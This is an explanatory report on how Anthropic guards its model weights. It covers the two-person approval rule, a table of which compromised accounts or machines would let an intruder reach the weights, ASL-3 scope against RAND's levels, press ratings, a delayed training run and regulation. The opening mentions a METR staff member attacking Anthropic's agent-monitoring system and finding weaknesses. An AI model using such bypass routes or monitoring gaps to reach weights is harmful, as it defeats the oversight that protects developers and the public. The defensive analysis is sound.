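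Anthropic has since added controls that it thinks would very likely have blocked this, but its after-the-fact review of agents' activity still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters. A staff member of METR, an organization that tests AI models, spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. These findings are about the monitoring of AI agents and don't establish that the logs of access to the weights have similar gaps, though an intruder could reach the weights through an agent with access to a sensitive cluster.

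### How approval by two people works

At Anthropic, an employee who needs access to model weights has to go through several steps:

1. The employee logs in with a *physical security key*, a small device that proves the person has it in hand.
2. The employee gives a reason for the request.
3. A second person authorizes it at the time of the request.
4. The access ends automatically after a limited period.

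The rule is meant to ensure that stealing any one account is not enough. How well it works depends on what the intruder controls. The outcomes below are inferred from the published steps.

| What the intruder controls | Likely outcome |
|---|---|
| An administrator's password | The login fails without the physical key |
| The administrator's laptop | The intruder can send a request after the administrator has logged in, but a second person still has to approve it |
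| The same laptop during an approved session | The intruder can use the administrator's access until it expires |
| Two authorized people's laptops | The intruder can request access on one and approve it on the other |
| The system that enforces the rule | The intruder may be able to switch the rule off or add a new approver |
| A model server | The intruder can read the weights from memory without sending a request |

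The rule helps most in the second row's case, because an intruder with a valid login would still have to convince the approver that the request was genuine. The approver should check by phone or in person with the colleague whose login was used, since the intruder may control that colleague's email and chat. If approvers receive dozens of routine requests a day, they may stop reading them.

Reducing the number of authorized people strengthens the rule more than it might seem. Suppose an intruder has a 5% chance of taking over each authorized person's computer, independently of the others. With 20 authorized people, the chance of getting at least one computer is about 64%, and the chance of getting at least two is

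$$1 - 0.95^{20} - 20 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^{19} \approx 0.26$$

With five authorized people, an intruder has a 23% chance of taking over at least one of their computers and about a 2% chance of taking over at least two. Requiring a second approval therefore divides the risk by about ten in this group, and by about two and a half in the larger one. The actual protection is weaker because the chances aren't independent: an intruder who has taken over one computer can use it to deceive the others' owners. The calculation still gives some support to the RAND experts who wanted to limit access to the low tens of people.

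The two-person approval rule applies to employees, but programs also have to read the weights whenever a model server starts, and requiring two people to approve every restart of a large service would be impractical. An intruder who controls the scheduler could use this automatic access without triggering an approval request. Anthropic says it has reduced the number of both human and automated accounts with standing access. Reducing the automated ones addresses this problem more directly than requiring a second approver.

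The people who manage the approval system should be different from those who use it, and changes to its rules should need a second person's approval. Otherwise an intruder could bypass the system with a single account that has the right permissions. Anthropic applies extra review to changes in its security code and requires digital signatures on them, so an intruder with one developer's account should find it hard to weaken the system through its code. To save time, Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files.

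### Attackers in and out of scope

Anthropic designed ASL-3 to protect against criminal groups, terrorists, hacktivists, corporate espionage teams and ordinary insiders. It also covers state-sponsored groups that attack many targets indiscriminately. It does not cover states that specifically target Anthropic, for example with new methods of attack or by recruiting an employee. It also does not cover about ten non-state groups with resources comparable to those of such states.

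Anthropic drew this boundary because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these attackers' ability to do harm. That reasoning makes sense if the danger is a small group building a biological weapon, since a powerful state doesn't need a chatbot's help with that. It makes less sense if the state wants the model to speed up its own AI research or find software flaws, uses that have become more important since 2025. In its August 2026 post, Anthropic described Mythos as capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, but the August Risk Report still left states with new chains of zero-days out of scope.

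Among insiders, ASL-3 covers only "basic" ones, who have no access to systems that process model weights and can't request it. Anyone who has such access, or can request it for a limited time, is a "sophisticated" insider and out of scope. ASL-3 therefore doesn't promise protection against a malicious researcher who is entitled to ask for the weights, although requiring two people to approve access would still make theft harder.

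By contrast, a developer at RAND's SL3 should likely be able to stop even an employee with inside access. A developer could therefore fully meet Anthropic's standard and still fall below SL3.

In August Anthropic admitted that it could not withstand sophisticated insiders or states with new chains of zero-days, and said that no other frontier developer could either. The admission is credible because the company knows its own systems. The claim about other developers is harder for it to know and also serves its interests. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects the problem to get harder because its computers are spread over more providers, some with less mature security, and its attackers are becoming more capable. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive by comparison as Anthropic blocks distillation and checks its customers more strictly.

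### The December ratings

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported the ratings that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes two former US security officials. Brianna Rosen, who worked at the National Security Council and has studied the companies' security, said the labs were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the NSA, said they should do much more and "frankly be required to".

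Rosen is now research director at IAPS, according to World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*. Her judgment therefore isn't fully independent of the 2025 IAPS interview study. She expects higher security levels to require systems without outside connections, tight control of suppliers and less access for staff. These measures would make it slower to adjust and improve models, at a real economic cost.

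An outside assessor can more easily show that a developer falls short of a security level than that it meets one. If the assessor learns from a reliable source that a developer lacks one of SL3's important measures, that is good evidence that it is below SL3. But RAND's lists are only a minimum, so having every measure doesn't prove that a developer meets SL3. To find out, an assessor would have to search or attack the real systems.

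Outsiders without access to those systems have to rely on published documents, interviews and former employees. That information goes out of date quickly at a company that spent much of the year changing its security. Outsiders would also struggle to tell "at SL3" from "slightly below" it, because the difference may depend on a few unpublished exceptions.

The more important claim is that neither company reaches SL4. It is better supported for Anthropic, because Anthropic's own standard excludes targeted state operations, and SL4 should stop most of those. According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), OpenAI replied publicly that model security is one of its main priorities and that it uses several layers of protection, including AI tools. As reported, the reply doesn't specify which attackers OpenAI thinks it can stop.

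Anthropic responded that protecting the most advanced models is a matter of national security and that companies and governments have to work together on it. Rosen likewise thinks the companies need classified assessments of the threat. A company that doesn't know which flaws a foreign intelligence service is using can spend heavily and still leave the relevant one open. But several of the measures in this dispute, such as removing standing access, don't require classified information.

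### A delayed training run

Four days before the ratings appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. He said the delay was for better security and alignment and was not a response to a particular incident (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the training moved from November to January. Amodei warned that Anthropic may wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

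Mathur describes what Anthropic is doing in the meantime:

- It has set up highly restricted clusters to train and run its most sensitive models, and plans to move more research into similar environments.
- It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.
- It is replacing outside software libraries with its own versions, which Claude helps to write.
- It is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, after dozens of technical staff had already moved.

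The restricted clusters are the most relevant to weight theft because they resemble the separation that RAND and the SL5 Task Force recommend. How much they help depends on whether the same weights also run on ordinary machines, and on who is allowed to administer the clusters.

Outsiders can't tell whether the 18,000 fixes closed routes to the weights or mostly corrected minor settings, because they don't know how serious the issues were. Amodei said the number was typical of what companies find when they use AI to look for flaws. The fixes suggest that an attacker with similar tools could have found many of the same flaws earlier.

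Anthropic's own libraries would have kept out the tampered version of axios that reached OpenAI in March. But they have far fewer users than a popular public library, so fewer people will notice mistakes in them. Using them also makes the company's build system a more valuable target.

Six weeks is long enough to remove accounts, change settings and move work to a stricter cluster. The delay may therefore bring Anthropic closer to SL3 or help it meet that level more reliably, but it can't deliver the parts of SL4 and SL5 that depend on new hardware. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic has made a real sacrifice for security, though the length of the delay is better evidence of its effort than of how much its security improved.

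### Cloud staff and Anthropic's own standard

Anthropic's models also run on cloud companies' machines, where the provider's staff may be able to reach the weights. Anthropic counts corporate espionage teams among the attackers it protects against, and some cloud companies build their own AI models. A critic can therefore argue that these companies' staff are an obvious example of such a team, and that Anthropic falls short of its own ASL-3 standard unless it can keep its weights from them.

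The standard's wording arguably supports Anthropic. It excludes sophisticated insiders, defined as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. A cloud administrator who controls the relevant servers fits that definition, even though it appears in a note about Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic also promised to be highly protected against *most* attackers' attempts, which allows for some to succeed.

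Anthropic includes attacks on cloud providers among the threats it considered, and it requires outside partners to have security controls equivalent to its own. The controls include protection against insiders, audit logs, code review by several people, and approval before anyone gets access to deploy a model. If the partners enforce them, a single dishonest administrator at a partner should have trouble copying the weights unnoticed.

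The defense works much better against one administrator acting alone than against a cloud company whose management decides to look at the weights, because the company would be enforcing the controls against itself. The exclusion for insiders was hardly written for that case, so Anthropic would do better to state openly that it trusts its cloud providers as companies. That trust would be defensible, since a provider caught stealing a customer's model could lose many other customers, and Anthropic has contracts it can enforce in court. But the technical controls don't remove the need for it.

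Confidential computing could reduce the need for this trust, but it is not among the ten controls that ai.rud.is lists. Anthropic may use it somewhere without disclosing it, but outsiders cannot assume that it does.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a framework that includes how they secure the weights of unreleased models. The state's attorney general can seek penalties from a developer that doesn't follow its own framework. The law doesn't set a minimum level of security or require an outside audit, so a developer can comply even if its framework openly excludes defense against state attackers. Anthropic addresses the law in documents separate from its Risk Reports and warns that those reports may not cover everything regulators require.

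The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter must specify which attackers their security should withstand, including insiders, and adopt measures to match. They report to the European Commission's AI Office, which can ask for more information. The office can check these reports, but reading a developer's description of its controls doesn't test them as an attack would.

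Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, goes further by proposing a US law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits. Mathur reports that regulators could then block the training or internal use of a model if they found its risks unacceptable, and that developers would have to assess their security before training begins. This timing matters because weights are worth stealing as soon as training produces them, and a check before public release might come months later.

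Anthropic has brought in evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture, who have "employee-like access" to its models, according to Johnson. It also hires specialists to attack its systems, and says its early outside audits led to important suggestions for its ASL-3 controls. But its certifications follow general standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which have gaps when applied to frontier AI, and its 2025 account includes no results from attempts to steal the weights. An evaluator with an employee's access could test the approval rule by requesting the weights for an invented reason and seeing whether anyone calls to check.
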